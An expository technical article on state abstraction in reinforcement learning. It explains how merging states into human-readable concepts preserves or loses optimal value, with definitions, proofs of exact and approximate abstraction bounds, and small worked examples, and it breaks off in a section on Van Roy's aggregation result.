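# Concepts as state abstractions in reinforcement learning: when a reduced state space preserves optimal behaviour

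## States, values and concepts: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns, by trial and error, which actions bring the most reward over time. The agent moves through a sequence of states, and even a simple task can have too many states to list. A video game, for example, has a separate state for nearly every arrangement of its pixels. State abstraction merges states so that the agent treats many situations as one. Much of the research on it aims at speed, since a problem with fewer states is easier to solve. Another aim is to make the agent's choices understandable to people. If the agent chooses actions based on a few properties that people have words for, such as whether a door is open, a person can follow its choices and correct a property it has misread.

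For example, a conservation model for managing two endangered species that affect each other, the sea otter and the northern abalone, has 819 states, which makes its policy too long for any manager to take in. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues cut the model to ten states in 2020 and lost 2.8% of the value, according to Yang, Cho and Chades (2026) in *Windowed A-K-MDP*. Their method merges only states that share an optimal action, but it still lost value because a policy computed on the merged states may not choose that action. To say when merging loses no value, we need to define the agent's original problem.

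### The original problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), rewards R(s, a) and a discount factor γ. At each step the agent observes its state s, takes an action a, receives the reward R(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. Where a task violates this assumption, one can typically restore it by adding the last few steps to the state, as Abel (2020) points out in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. Merging states instead removes information, so it can break the assumption in a task that satisfied it.

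The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. A reward of 1 at every step forever is therefore worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This quantity, which is 10 when γ = 0.9, is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state, a = π(s). The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

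V^π(s) = E[ R(s_0, a_0) + γ R(s_1, a_1) + γ² R(s_2, a_2) + … ], with s_0 = s.

The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy achieves from s. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), summed over next states s′.

In each state s, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q*, so V*(s) is the largest of that state's action values. If several actions tie for the highest value, an optimal policy can take any of them. For any other policy π, the value loss at s is V*(s) − V^π(s).

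One can report either the loss at the worst state or the average loss over states. Yang and colleagues use the worst state because an average can hide a large loss in a rare but critical state. Raman, Milani and Fang, whose example closes this section, score a policy by its average value over starting states. The same policy can score quite differently on the two measures.

### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state s of the original problem, called a ground state, to an abstract state φ(s). The ground states that share an abstract state form a cell. Each ground state belongs to exactly one cell, so the cells partition the state space.

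Using an abstract policy in the original problem is easy. The agent looks up the cell of its current state and takes the action that the policy gives for that cell:

π(s) = π_φ(φ(s)).

A policy on the reduced state space must apply the same rule to every state in a cell. If two states in a cell need different actions, the policy will choose the wrong action in at least one of them.

Choosing the abstract policy takes more machinery. One approach is to build a smaller MDP whose states are the cells, solve it, and carry the solution back. The usual recipe is the one in Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, which builds on a framework that Li, Walsh and Littman published in 2006. Each ground state receives a weight ω(s) between 0 and 1, and the weights within a cell add up to 1. The reward for action a in cell z is then the weighted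 average of the rewards in its ground states,

R_φ(z, a) = Σ ω(s) R(s, a), summed over s in z,

and the probability of moving from z to a cell z′ is the weighted average of the chances of landing anywhere in z′:

T_φ(z′ | z, a) = Σ ω(s) Σ T(s′ | s, a), summed over s in z and s′ in z′.

Yang and colleagues weight all states in a cell equally. This is the obvious default, but the abstraction does not require it.

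The result is an MDP, but it may not represent the original accurately. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with five states and two actions, a and b. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. From 2a, action a leads to state 3 with reward 0; from 2b, it leads to state 4 with reward 1. Once 2a and 2b are merged, action a leads to state 3 if the agent took a on the previous step, and to state 4 if it took b. The merged state alone doesn't determine the transition probabilities, so the Markov property fails. Weighting 2a and 2b equally produces an abstract MDP in which action a leads to state 3 or state 4 with probability one half each, although these transitions are deterministic in the original. Other weights give other probabilities. Vereecken and colleagues conclude that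 an abstraction is compatible with a range of abstract MDPs, any of which could be used to derive a policy.

### Concepts as a partition of states

In this literature, a concept is a human-readable property of a state, in the simplest case a yes-or-no property. The design that bases decisions on concepts comes from image classification. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, graded the severity of arthritis from knee x-rays. A model g takes an x-ray x and outputs values for clinical concepts such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and a model f computes the grade from those values alone, so the prediction has the form f(g(x)). A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can therefore overwrite that value, and f will recompute the grade. Correcting a concept value while the trained model runs is called a test-time intervention. How well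 it works depends on concept accuracy, the share of cases in which g predicts a concept correctly, because the values that g predicts and f uses must match what the person means by each concept.

*LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) describes the same design for reinforcement learning. A state replaces the x-ray, an action replaces the grade, and the concept-based policy is π(s) = f(g(s)), where g is the concept predictor. A concept with more than two values can be split into yes-or-no concepts, one for each value. For DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key and open a door, Ye and colleagues list 12 such concepts, which become 46 yes-or-no concepts.

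The concept bank is the list of K candidate concepts, compiled by people or by a language model, from which a designer chooses a smaller set of k for the policy. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) build a bank of 12 concepts for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. They do this by placing thresholds on the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

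It was also Raman and colleagues who proposed treating concepts as a special case of state abstraction, and the argument is short. Take k yes-or-no concepts c_1, …, c_k and write down their values in a given state as a string of k zeros and ones:

g(s) = (c_1(s), …, c_k(s)).

Each state has exactly one string. Two states with the same string give the policy the same input, so it must treat them alike. The function g is therefore a state abstraction, with one cell for each string that occurs. There are 2^k possible strings, so there are at most 2^k cells.

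The actual number of cells is often far smaller, because many combinations of answers are impossible and a trained agent visits only some of the rest. The bank that Raman and colleagues compiled for the video game Pong has 228 concepts, which allow 2^228 strings, but they counted only 1,951 in 200,000 steps of play. By definition, adding a concept can split cells but never merge them. Any policy that was available before is still available, so an extra correct concept cannot lower the best achievable value. Designers still keep the number of concepts small because each one adds to what a person has to read.

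A learned predictor makes mistakes, so the cells its outputs define may differ from those the true concepts would give. The count of 2^k also assumes that the policy receives only zeros and ones. In their experiments, Raman and colleagues instead pass on the predictor's graded scores to preserve information. Scores of 0.6 and 2.3 may both count as "yes", but a policy can respond to the difference and so separate states that the concept merges. Researchers call this leakage, and to the extent that it occurs, theorems about the cells describe an idealised version of the policy.

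### A ring of four states

Raman and colleagues give the smallest useful example, a ring of four states numbered 1 to 4, where a step right from state 4 leads to state 1. The agent can go left, stay or go right. Any action in state 1 or 3 gives a reward of 1, and any action in state 2 or 4 gives a reward of 0. The paper doesn't give a discount factor for the example, but γ = 0.9 with equally likely starting states reproduces its numbers.

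An agent in state 1 or 3 should stay there and collect a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent in state 2 or 4 should step to either neighbour, which gives no reward now but a value of 10 from the next step on, discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The remaining action values follow from the formula for Q*. For instance, leaving state 1 gives 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, and staying in state 2 for one step gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

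| State | Q*, left | Q*, stay | Q*, right | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |

Without merging, the ring has 3⁴ = 81 policies that give one action per state. If the policy may use only one concept, there are two cells and so 3² = 9 policies.

The concept "even" divides the four states into the cells {1, 3} and {2, 4}. States 1 and 3 have identical rows in the table, as do states 2 and 4. The rule "stay if odd, go right if even" is optimal in every state, and the mean value is (10 + 9 + 10 + 9)/4 = 9.5, so the two cells can replace the four states without lowering the mean value.

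The concept "divisible by 3" divides the states into the cells {3} and {1, 2, 4}. In state 3 the agent stays, for a value of 10. No single action is optimal throughout the other cell, because the agent should stay in state 1 but move in either direction from states 2 and 4. If the rule for that cell is to stay, an agent that starts in 2 or 4 never receives a reward, and the mean value drops to 5. If the rule is to go right, the agent moves from 4 to 1 to 2 to 3 and stays there. State 2 keeps its optimal value of 9. State 1 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 instead of 10, because the agent leaves a state where it could have kept collecting rewards. State 4 is worth 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 instead of 9. The mean is (9.1 + 9 + 10 + 8.19)/4, or about 9.07, which Raman and colleagues round to 9.1. Going left gives the same mean, with the values of states 2 and 4 swapped.

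The error is at state 1, where the agent goes right and should stay. State 4 loses 0.81 even though going right is an optimal action there, as the table shows. Q* assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on, but the next step takes the agent to state 1, where the policy errs. A mistake in one state lowers the value of every state that leads to it, which is why the known limits on value loss grow with the effective horizon. The size of the loss also depends on the measure used, since the average loss is about 0.43 and the loss at the worst state is 0.9.

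In the abstract MDP for this concept, with equal weights, the cell {1, 2, 4} has a reward of 1/3, and going right leads to state 3 with probability 1/3. The cell's value x under going right satisfies x = 1/3 + 0.9 × (2/3 × x + 1/3 × 10), so x is about 8.33, against 3.33 for staying. The solution is to move, which is the best rule this concept allows. But 8.33 is not the value of any of the three states, nor their average, which is about 8.76. In the abstract MDP, an agent that keeps going right can take any number of steps to reach state 3, whereas on the real ring it takes at most three.

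On a ring this small, anyone who knows the rewards and transitions can check all nine policies by hand. A learning agent does not know them, and if it observes only the cell, going right from {1, 2, 4} sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes nothing, for reasons it cannot observe. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classify this as a partially observable problem, in which a policy that uses only the latest observation can in general be arbitrarily bad. Abel points out that an agent can learn a good policy only if its abstraction can express that policy, and that even then the agent may not learn it. For any set of concepts, one therefore has to ask whether a good policy exists on the reduced states and, if so, whether an agent will find it.

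## Exact abstractions: proofs of what must match for optimal behaviour to survive

How well an agent can do on the reduced states depends on what the merged states have in common. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted earlier merging rules into five classes by the quantity that must match exactly across merged states. Abel and colleagues object that exact rules allow few merges in a task where no two situations are quite alike. Approximate versions therefore allow small differences, with some loss of value.

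### Five conditions, strictest first

In what follows, s₁ and s₂ are any two ground states in the same cell. The strictest condition is model agreement. Merged states must give the same reward for every action a, and the same probability of moving into every cell z:

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a), summed over s′ in z.

The two states may lead to different ground states, as long as those ground states are in the same cell. The concept "even" on the ring of four states meets this condition. Going right leads from state 1 to 2 and from state 3 to 4, and both 2 and 4 are even.

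Next comes Q^π agreement. Write Q^π(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. Merged states must have equal action values under every policy:

Q^π(s₁, a) = Q^π(s₂, a) for every a and π.

Walsh, Li and Littman state this condition for all policies in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, but it makes sense only for policies that assign one action to each cell. On the ring, for example, a policy that stays in state 1 but leaves state 3 gives the two states different values, even though their models match.

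The remaining conditions concern only optimal behaviour. Q* agreement requires Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action. Best-action-and-value agreement requires that some action be optimal in every state of the cell and that V*(s₁) = V*(s₂), but the values of the other actions may differ. Best-action agreement requires only the shared optimal action. The concept "divisible by 3" fails even this condition, because states 1, 2 and 4 have no optimal action in common.

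Each condition implies the next. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives a short proof that model agreement implies Q^π agreement. Suppose a policy chooses one action per cell, and let d be the largest gap between an action value in the abstract MDP and the corresponding value in the original. The rewards match exactly, so any gap comes from later steps, which are discounted by γ. Hence d ≤ γd, so d = 0. Every state in a cell therefore has the cell's action values, which means the states agree on Q^π.

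The proof that Q^π agreement implies Q* agreement starts with any policy that chooses the same action in every state of a cell, then switches each cell to the action with the highest value. Merged states share their action values, so the improved policy also chooses one action per cell. There are finitely many such policies, so repeating this step must end, and it ends at an optimal policy, whose action values are Q*. The last two implications follow directly, the first because equal action values have the same maximum at the same actions, and the second because it only drops a requirement.

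None of these implications holds in reverse. In the table, γ = 0.9, the actions are left and right, and an episode ends after the reward unless a next state is listed.

| State | Left | Right | Q*, left | Q*, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays 9 | pays 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | pays 0, leads to W, where both actions pay 10 | pays 0 | 9 | 0 |
| C | pays 0, leads to X, where left pays 10 and right pays 0 | pays 0 | 9 | 0 |
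| D | pays 9 | pays 5 | 9 | 5 |
| E | pays 4 | pays 0 | 4 | 0 |

Each example merges A with one other state and leaves the rest separate. A and B have different rewards and transitions, but their action values are equal under every policy. A and C have the same Q*, but their action values differ under some policies. For instance, going left from C has zero value if the policy goes right in X. A and D have the same best action with the same value, but the value of the worse action differs. A and E share only the best action.

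Looser conditions allow more merging. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world whose states consist of a position (X, Y), a colour and a counter. The colour and counter each take d values. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another changes the counter, with a fixed penalty. Neither action helps the agent. Under Q* agreement, the agent can ignore the counter but must keep the colour, because it affects the value of a useless action. Under best-action-and-value agreement, the agent can ignore the colour too, and under best-action agreement it needs only X. The number of states grows with d² in the original problem and with d under Q* agreement, but does not depend on d under the two loosest conditions.

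### Earlier work behind the classes

Model agreement is what computer scientists call bisimulation. Givan, Dean and Greig applied it to MDPs in 2003 under the name model minimization, the search for the smallest equivalent model. One can find the coarsest partition that meets this condition by grouping states with equal rewards, then splitting any cell whose states differ in their chance of reaching some other cell, until no cell needs splitting. This requires full knowledge of the rewards and transitions, but not the solution. Whether two states can be merged also depends on which other states are merged, because the condition refers to the cells themselves.

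Ravindran and Barto generalised the idea to homomorphisms, which may also rename actions. A homomorphism maps each state s to an abstract state f(s) and each action a to an abstract action g_s(a), so the renaming can depend on the state. Rewards and transitions between cells must match after the renaming. A state abstraction is the special case in which actions keep their names. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) gives the example of a grid that is nearly symmetric about its diagonal, with the goal in the top right corner. Going up on one side of the diagonal corresponds to going right on the other, so merging mirror-image squares removes almost half the states. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the term more broadly, calling two Markov chains homomorphic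 if their value functions are linearly related.

Walsh and colleagues name no earlier method for Q^π agreement. Evaluating a fixed policy is a separate goal with its own conditions. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) derives some of these conditions for estimating a policy's value from data collected under another policy. Several older algorithms are based on Q* agreement, including Chapman and Kaelbling's G algorithm (1991).

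Best-action-and-value agreement goes back to McCallum's 1995 work on utile distinctions, which are distinctions between states that help an agent predict its reward. McCallum's U-tree algorithm starts with a coarse representation and adds a state variable when that variable's values predict different distributions of future reward. Jong and Stone (2005) object in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* that U-tree computes those distributions partly from its current representation, and that because of this circularity it is not guaranteed to converge on an optimal abstraction. They propose policy irrelevance, which applies best-action agreement to state variables.

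### What planning and Q-learning achieve

Planning here means solving the abstract MDP and using its optimal policy in the original problem. Q-learning needs no model. The agent keeps an estimate Q(z, a) for each cell and action, and after each step from s to s′ with reward r it moves the estimate for φ(s) and a part of the way towards

r + γ max Q(φ(s′), b), with the maximum over actions b.

Walsh and colleagues restate what Li and colleagues proved about both.

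| Merged states agree on | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | optimal | converges, optimal policy |
| Q^π for every policy | optimal | converges, optimal policy |
| Q* | optimal | converges, optimal policy |
| Best action and its value | optimal | may not converge, but its greedy policy is optimal |
| Best action only | can be suboptimal | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The planning results follow from the equation that defines the optimal action values q of the abstract MDP. In terms of the cell weights ω(s), it is

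q(z, a) = Σ ω(s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max q(φ(s′), b) ],

with the outer sum over s in z, the inner sum over s′ and the maximum over b. This equation has exactly one solution, so it is enough to guess values and check them.

Under Q* agreement, we can try setting q(z, a) to the Q*(s, a) that all states in z share. The maximum is then V*(s′), and the bracket is Q*(s, a). Since the bracket is equal for every state in z, its average is also Q*(s, a), so this choice of q satisfies the equation for any weights. The abstract MDP can therefore have the correct optimal values even if its transition probabilities are inaccurate.

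If merged states agree only on the best action and its value, we can guess instead that q(z, a) is the weighted average of Q*(s, a) over the cell. This average is V* for the shared best action and at most V* for any other, so the maximum is V* and the equation holds. Another action can tie for the maximum only if it is optimal in every state with positive weight. So if every state has positive weight, any optimal abstract policy is also optimal in the original problem. The argument fails if V* differs within a cell, because no single number then gives the value of arriving there.

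States A and D show why Q-learning may fail to converge when only the best action and its value match. Going right yields 0 in A and 5 in D, so the shared estimate for going right depends on how often the agent visits each state. If the agent keeps changing its behaviour, the estimate can keep moving. Under a fixed behaviour policy, the mix of visits settles and so does the estimate, as Walsh and colleagues proved. In both cases the estimate ends up no higher than 5, while going left is worth 9, so the agent correctly chooses left.

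*On Q-Learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) proves that Q* agreement is necessary and sufficient for Q-learning to converge. This is consistent with the result for fixed behaviour if "converge" means converge to Q*, because the estimate for A and D settles on a blend of 0 and 5, which is neither state's true value.

Checking for Q* agreement, or for agreement on the best action and its value, generally requires knowing Q*, and an agent that knows Q* no longer needs an abstraction. Walsh and colleagues address this problem by transferring abstractions between tasks. Their algorithm solves a sample of source tasks, finds the state variables that the chosen condition requires in each, and keeps for new tasks every variable required in at least one source task. The guarantees for planning and Q-learning still hold if the sample is large, but the algorithm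 may drop a necessary variable if the sample is small or the new task is unusual.

### When only the best action matches

Best-action agreement guarantees that a good policy exists on the merged states, since the policy can take the optimal action shared by the states in each cell. Jong and Stone give a small task in which neither planning nor Q-learning finds that policy. The task has three states, not counting a duplicate starting state, and two actions, a and b.

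| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pays 0, leads to Rich | pays 1, leads to Poor |
| Rich | pays 3, ends | pays 3, ends |
| Poor | pays 0, ends | pays 1, ends |

With γ = 0.9, action a is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 at the start and b is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the agent should take a. Action b is optimal in both Rich and Poor, so best-action agreement permits merging them. After the merge, the agent can still follow the policy "a at the start, then b" and earn 2.7.

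In the merged problem, let v be the value of the merged cell. At the start, a is worth 0.9v and b is worth 1 + 0.9v, so b looks better by 1 whatever v is, and therefore for any weighting of the two states. With equal weights, v is 2 and b appears to be worth 2.8. In the original task, b returns 1.9, which is 0.8 less than the optimum.

Q-learning makes the same mistake. Both of its estimates at the start use the same estimated value for the merged cell, so they never reflect the advantage of reaching Rich, and more experience doesn't help. A method that tries out whole policies and compares the rewards they earn would find that "a, then b" earns more. Walsh and colleagues therefore remark that policy search may still work under best-action agreement.

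Hutter's counterexample has a different cause. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. Action a gives a reward of 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action b gives a reward of 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to either state with equal probability. If γ = 0, so that only the next reward counts, a is better in both states. But if the two states are merged, b looks better, because an agent that always takes a stays in state 0 and averages a reward of 1/6, while an agent that always takes b spends half its time in state 1 and averages 1/4. The same reversal occurs for any γ below 2/5, and Hutter states that other examples cover every γ.

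With fixed weights on the two states, a would have the higher weighted average, because it yields more in each state. The ranking can reverse only if the weights depend on the action. Majeed and Hutter argue that this is the realistic case, since weights derived from an agent's experience depend on the action.

Best-action agreement nevertheless has a practical attraction, which is that one can test for it from learned policies. A set of variables is policy irrelevant at state s if some action a satisfies

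Q*(s′, a) ≥ Q*(s′, a′) for every action a′ and every state s′ that differs from s only in those variables.

When the model is known, one can solve the problem, list the optimal actions in each such s′, and check whether any action is on every list. Ties make learned values harder to use. In one run on the toy task, Q-learning estimated the values of the two actions in Rich as 3.00 and 2.60, although both are worth 3. Anyone who took these estimates as exact would conclude that only a is optimal in Rich, and therefore that the agent must distinguish Rich from Poor.

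Jong and Stone therefore compare estimates from many independent runs, 25 in their experiments. For each candidate action a, they use a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired samples without assuming a normal distribution, to check whether a is at least as good as each alternative in each s′. The score of a is its lowest p-value. If the highest score among the candidates exceeds 0.05, the variables count as irrelevant. Variables are thus dropped unless there is significant evidence that they matter, so noisy data favour dropping them, although Jong and Stone report p-values orders of magnitude below the threshold whenever a variable did matter. They also offer a version that fits a Bayesian model to the agent's experience, samples MDPs from it and solves each one, which needs less data but more computation.

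Variables that are individually irrelevant may not be irrelevant together. If a state includes two copies of an important variable, each copy is irrelevant given the other, but dropping both loses the information. Tests for irrelevance therefore have to cover sets of variables as well as single ones.

The main trial was the Taxi task, in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger and drives to a destination, with 500 possible states. The destination should not matter until the passenger is aboard. With the passenger waiting at one corner, the destination tested as irrelevant at every taxi position. With the passenger inside, it tested as relevant everywhere except at four squares from which driving north is always optimal. Jong and Stone then trained a rule learner to extend these results to unvisited states. In their slides for *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*,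 they mark the rule about the destination as good and the other three rules as bad. Two of the bad rules came from errors in testing or classification, and the third held only for that map.

Because of such errors and the counterexample, Jong and Stone place each abstraction inside an option instead of merging states outright. An option is a subroutine that the agent can choose as if it were a single action, and here it ignores the dropped variables while it runs. The high-level agent still sees the full state and learns to avoid options that do badly. On 10 × 10 Taxi maps with random obstacles, agents with these options reached an optimal policy much faster than plain Q-learning.

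### Abstractions that are not Markov

Only model agreement ensures that the abstract process is Markov, but the planning proof under Q* agreement shows that optimal behaviour can survive even if it is not. Hutter extended the result to environments that are not MDPs by treating the agent's entire history as its state.

Hutter's example has four states in two cells, and the agent's actions have no effect. With γ = 0.9, one state in the first cell gives a reward of about 0.24 and leads to each cell with probability one half. The other gives no reward and always leads to the second cell. Although their transitions differ, both states have a value of about 4.74, and both states in the second cell have a value of about 5.26. Grouping the states into these cells therefore preserves their values. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulates this process over 40 runs and shows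 Q-learning converging to these values.

One consequence is a limit on how many cells any problem needs. Hutter groups histories whose Q* values are nearly equal and proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, at most (3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A| cells suffice to keep the value loss below ε′, where |A| is the number of actions. This limit does not depend on the size of the original problem, but it is still large. With γ = 0.9, two actions and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, it is nine million cells.

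Majeed and Hutter extend the theory to homomorphisms and use a grid to show the benefit of merging states whose models differ. Starting from the nearly symmetric grid, they swap the effects of "up" and "down" at a square below the diagonal. Going up used to lead to a neighbour with value 3.74 and now leads to one with value 3.01, so they add the discounted difference, 0.73γ, to the reward for going up and subtract it from the reward for going down, which keeps the action values unchanged. Altering every square on that side this way leaves hardly any two squares with matching models. A method that requires matching models then keeps roughly the original number of states, while merging by Q* still removes almost half.

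Their theorem applies when merged state-action pairs differ in Q* by at most ε. An optimal policy for any abstract MDP built from the cells, with any weights, then loses at most 4ε/(1 − γ)² in value in every state of the original problem, whether or not the abstract process is Markov. If ε = 0, the policy is optimal in the original problem. For γ = 0.9 the bound is 400ε. Rewards between 0 and 1 cap every value at 10, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.025.

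No such guarantee holds when merged states match only in V*. Majeed and Hutter note that a policy with one fixed action per cell can then be arbitrarily bad in the original problem. For example, left gives 9 and right gives 0 in state A, and the values are swapped in state B. The two states have the same V*, but any single action is wrong in one of them. A homomorphism can still merge them, because it can treat left in one state and right in the other as the same abstract action.

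## Approximate abstractions: proved limits on the value lost

An approximate abstraction merges states whose Q* values are close but not equal. The abstraction error ε is the largest Q-distance between two states in the same cell, so merged states differ by at most ε in the optimal value of any action. The main theorem of Abel and colleagues, first published in 2016, turns this number into a limit on value loss. If the agent solves the abstract MDP and follows the resulting policy π in the original problem, then in every state s

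V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

The value lost is at most twice the abstraction error ε times the square of the effective horizon. This limit holds for any weights ω within the cells, and at ε = 0 it reduces to the exact result for Q* agreement. Hutter had already proved the same limit in a different way.

### The proof in three steps

Let q(z, a) again be the optimal action values of the abstract MDP. Step one shows that they are close to the true ones:

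|q(φ(s), a) − Q*(s, a)| ≤ ε/(1 − γ) for every state s and action a.

Abel and colleagues imagine a process that follows the abstract MDP for T steps and the original problem from then on. With T = 0, its values are Q*. Each further abstract step discounts the existing error by γ and adds at most ε, because a weighted average of Q* over a cell lies within ε of every member's Q*. After T steps the error is at most ε(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), which approaches ε/(1 − γ) as T grows. *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024), which extends the theorem to games between players, gives a shorter argument. Let d be the largest gap between q and Q*. Errors in the value of the next cell contribute at most γd to this gap, and averaging over the current cell contributes at most ε. Therefore d ≤ ε + γd, so d ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

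Step two shows that the best abstract action is nearly best in the original problem. Take a state s in cell z, let a* be an optimal action in s, and let b be the action with the highest q(z, b). Then

Q*(s, a*) ≤ q(z, a*) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ q(z, b) + ε/(1 − γ) ≤ Q*(s, b) + 2ε/(1 − γ).

The outer inequalities come from step one, and the middle one holds because b has the highest abstract value. So an agent that takes b once and acts optimally afterwards loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

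Step three bounds the total loss when the agent follows the abstract policy at every time step. The agent's loss in a state is the loss from the current action plus γ times the expected loss in the next state. If L is the largest loss in any state, then L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + γL, and so L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)².

### What the limit amounts to in numbers

With rewards between 0 and 1, no loss can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the theorem adds information only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2. This threshold is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Values can reach 100 when γ = 0.99, so the values of merged states must differ by less than 1/20,000 of that maximum.

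The concept "divisible by 3" on the ring of four states is far from meeting this requirement. Staying is worth 10 in state 1 but 8.1 in states 2 and 4, which are in the same cell, so ε = 1.9. With γ = 0.9, the limit on the loss is 2 × 1.9/0.01 = 380, although the largest possible value is 10 and the true loss at the worst state is 0.9.

Each step of the proof contributes to the discrepancy. Step one allows the abstract values to be wrong by up to 19, but with equal weights the largest error on the ring is about 2.2, for staying in state 1. Step two allows a single action to lose up to 38 in value, but the wrong move in state 1 loses 0.9. Step three assumes that the agent loses value this way at every time step, but on the ring it does so at most once.

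### One horizon factor less

A different way of choosing actions removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ). In each cell, average Q* over the member states with any fixed weights, and take the action b with the highest average. Let s be any state in the cell and a* an optimal action there. Since each average is within ε of the value in s,

Q*(s, a*) ≤ average of Q*(·, a*) + ε ≤ average of Q*(·, b) + ε ≤ Q*(s, b) + 2ε.

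Each action now loses at most 2ε in value, compared with 2ε/(1 − γ) in step two. Adding up these losses as in step three gives a total loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in every state. With rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is informative for any discount factor whenever ε is below 0.5.

No policy with one fixed action per cell can guarantee a much smaller loss. Suppose two merged states each lead only back to themselves. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 1 − ε. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The Q-distance between the states is ε. Either action loses ε at every step in one of the two states, for a discounted total of ε/(1 − γ). The limit of 2ε/(1 − γ) is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible.

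An agent would need Q* to compute these averages, so the result is mainly useful for showing how well a policy on the cells can do. Abel defines an abstraction's value loss as the smallest worst-state loss that a policy on the cells can achieve, and this is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). If we instead choose the policy on the cells with the highest average value over the starting states, its average loss is no larger than that of Abel's policy. Its average loss is therefore within the same limit, though its loss in a particular state may exceed it. The two policies can differ because there may be no policy on the cells that is best from every state. On the ring, going right is better from state 2 and going left is better from state 4.

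For "divisible by 3" the new limit is 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38, still well above the largest possible value of 10. The rule nevertheless does well, because with equal weights the average Q* in the cell {1, 2, 4} is 9.03 for moving either way and 8.73 for staying. The agent therefore moves, as it does under the best rule for this concept.

### Where the other factor comes from

A planner with only the abstract MDP chooses actions using q, which can be wrong by ε/(1 − γ), while an average of Q* is wrong by at most ε. The error builds up because the abstract MDP applies the same weights each time the agent enters a cell. If the weights favour states the agent seldom visits, they add the same error at every step.

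Three states are enough to show this. Let γ = 0.9, and let only state D offer a choice.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | stay | 0.8 | D | 8 |
| D | leave | 0 | P | 7.2 |
| P | any | 0.8 | D | 8 |
| X | any | 0.9 | P | 8.1 |

If P and X, whose Q-distance is 0.1, are merged with all the weight on X, the merged cell in the abstract MDP gives a reward of 0.9 and leads back to itself, so its value is 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Leaving D appears to be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, more than the 8 from staying, so the planner leaves. In the original problem, the agent arrives in P, never reaches X, and alternates between D and P. Its value in D is 3.79, a loss of 4.21.

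Choosing by average Q* would have kept the agent in D, with no loss. On any problem with this ε and γ, it loses at most 2 × 0.1/0.1 = 2. The planner's loss is more than double that, so the smaller limit does not apply to planning in an abstract MDP with arbitrary weights. Adjusting the rewards can make the loss approach γε/((1 − γ)²(1 + γ)). For γ close to 1, this is about a quarter of Abel and colleagues' limit, so the square of 1 − γ in their theorem is necessary. The planner makes the same mistake with equal weights if the cell contains a hundred copies of X.

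### Van Roy's example

The need for the square was known before the 2016 theorem, in a slightly different setting. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, studied an agent that stores one number v(z) for each cell as an estimate of V*. To update v(z), it computes the best one-step lookahead in every state of the cell,

max over a of R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(φ(s′)),

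and takes the weighted average of the results. Repeating this leads to a fixed point, and the agent then acts by the same lookahead from its true state.

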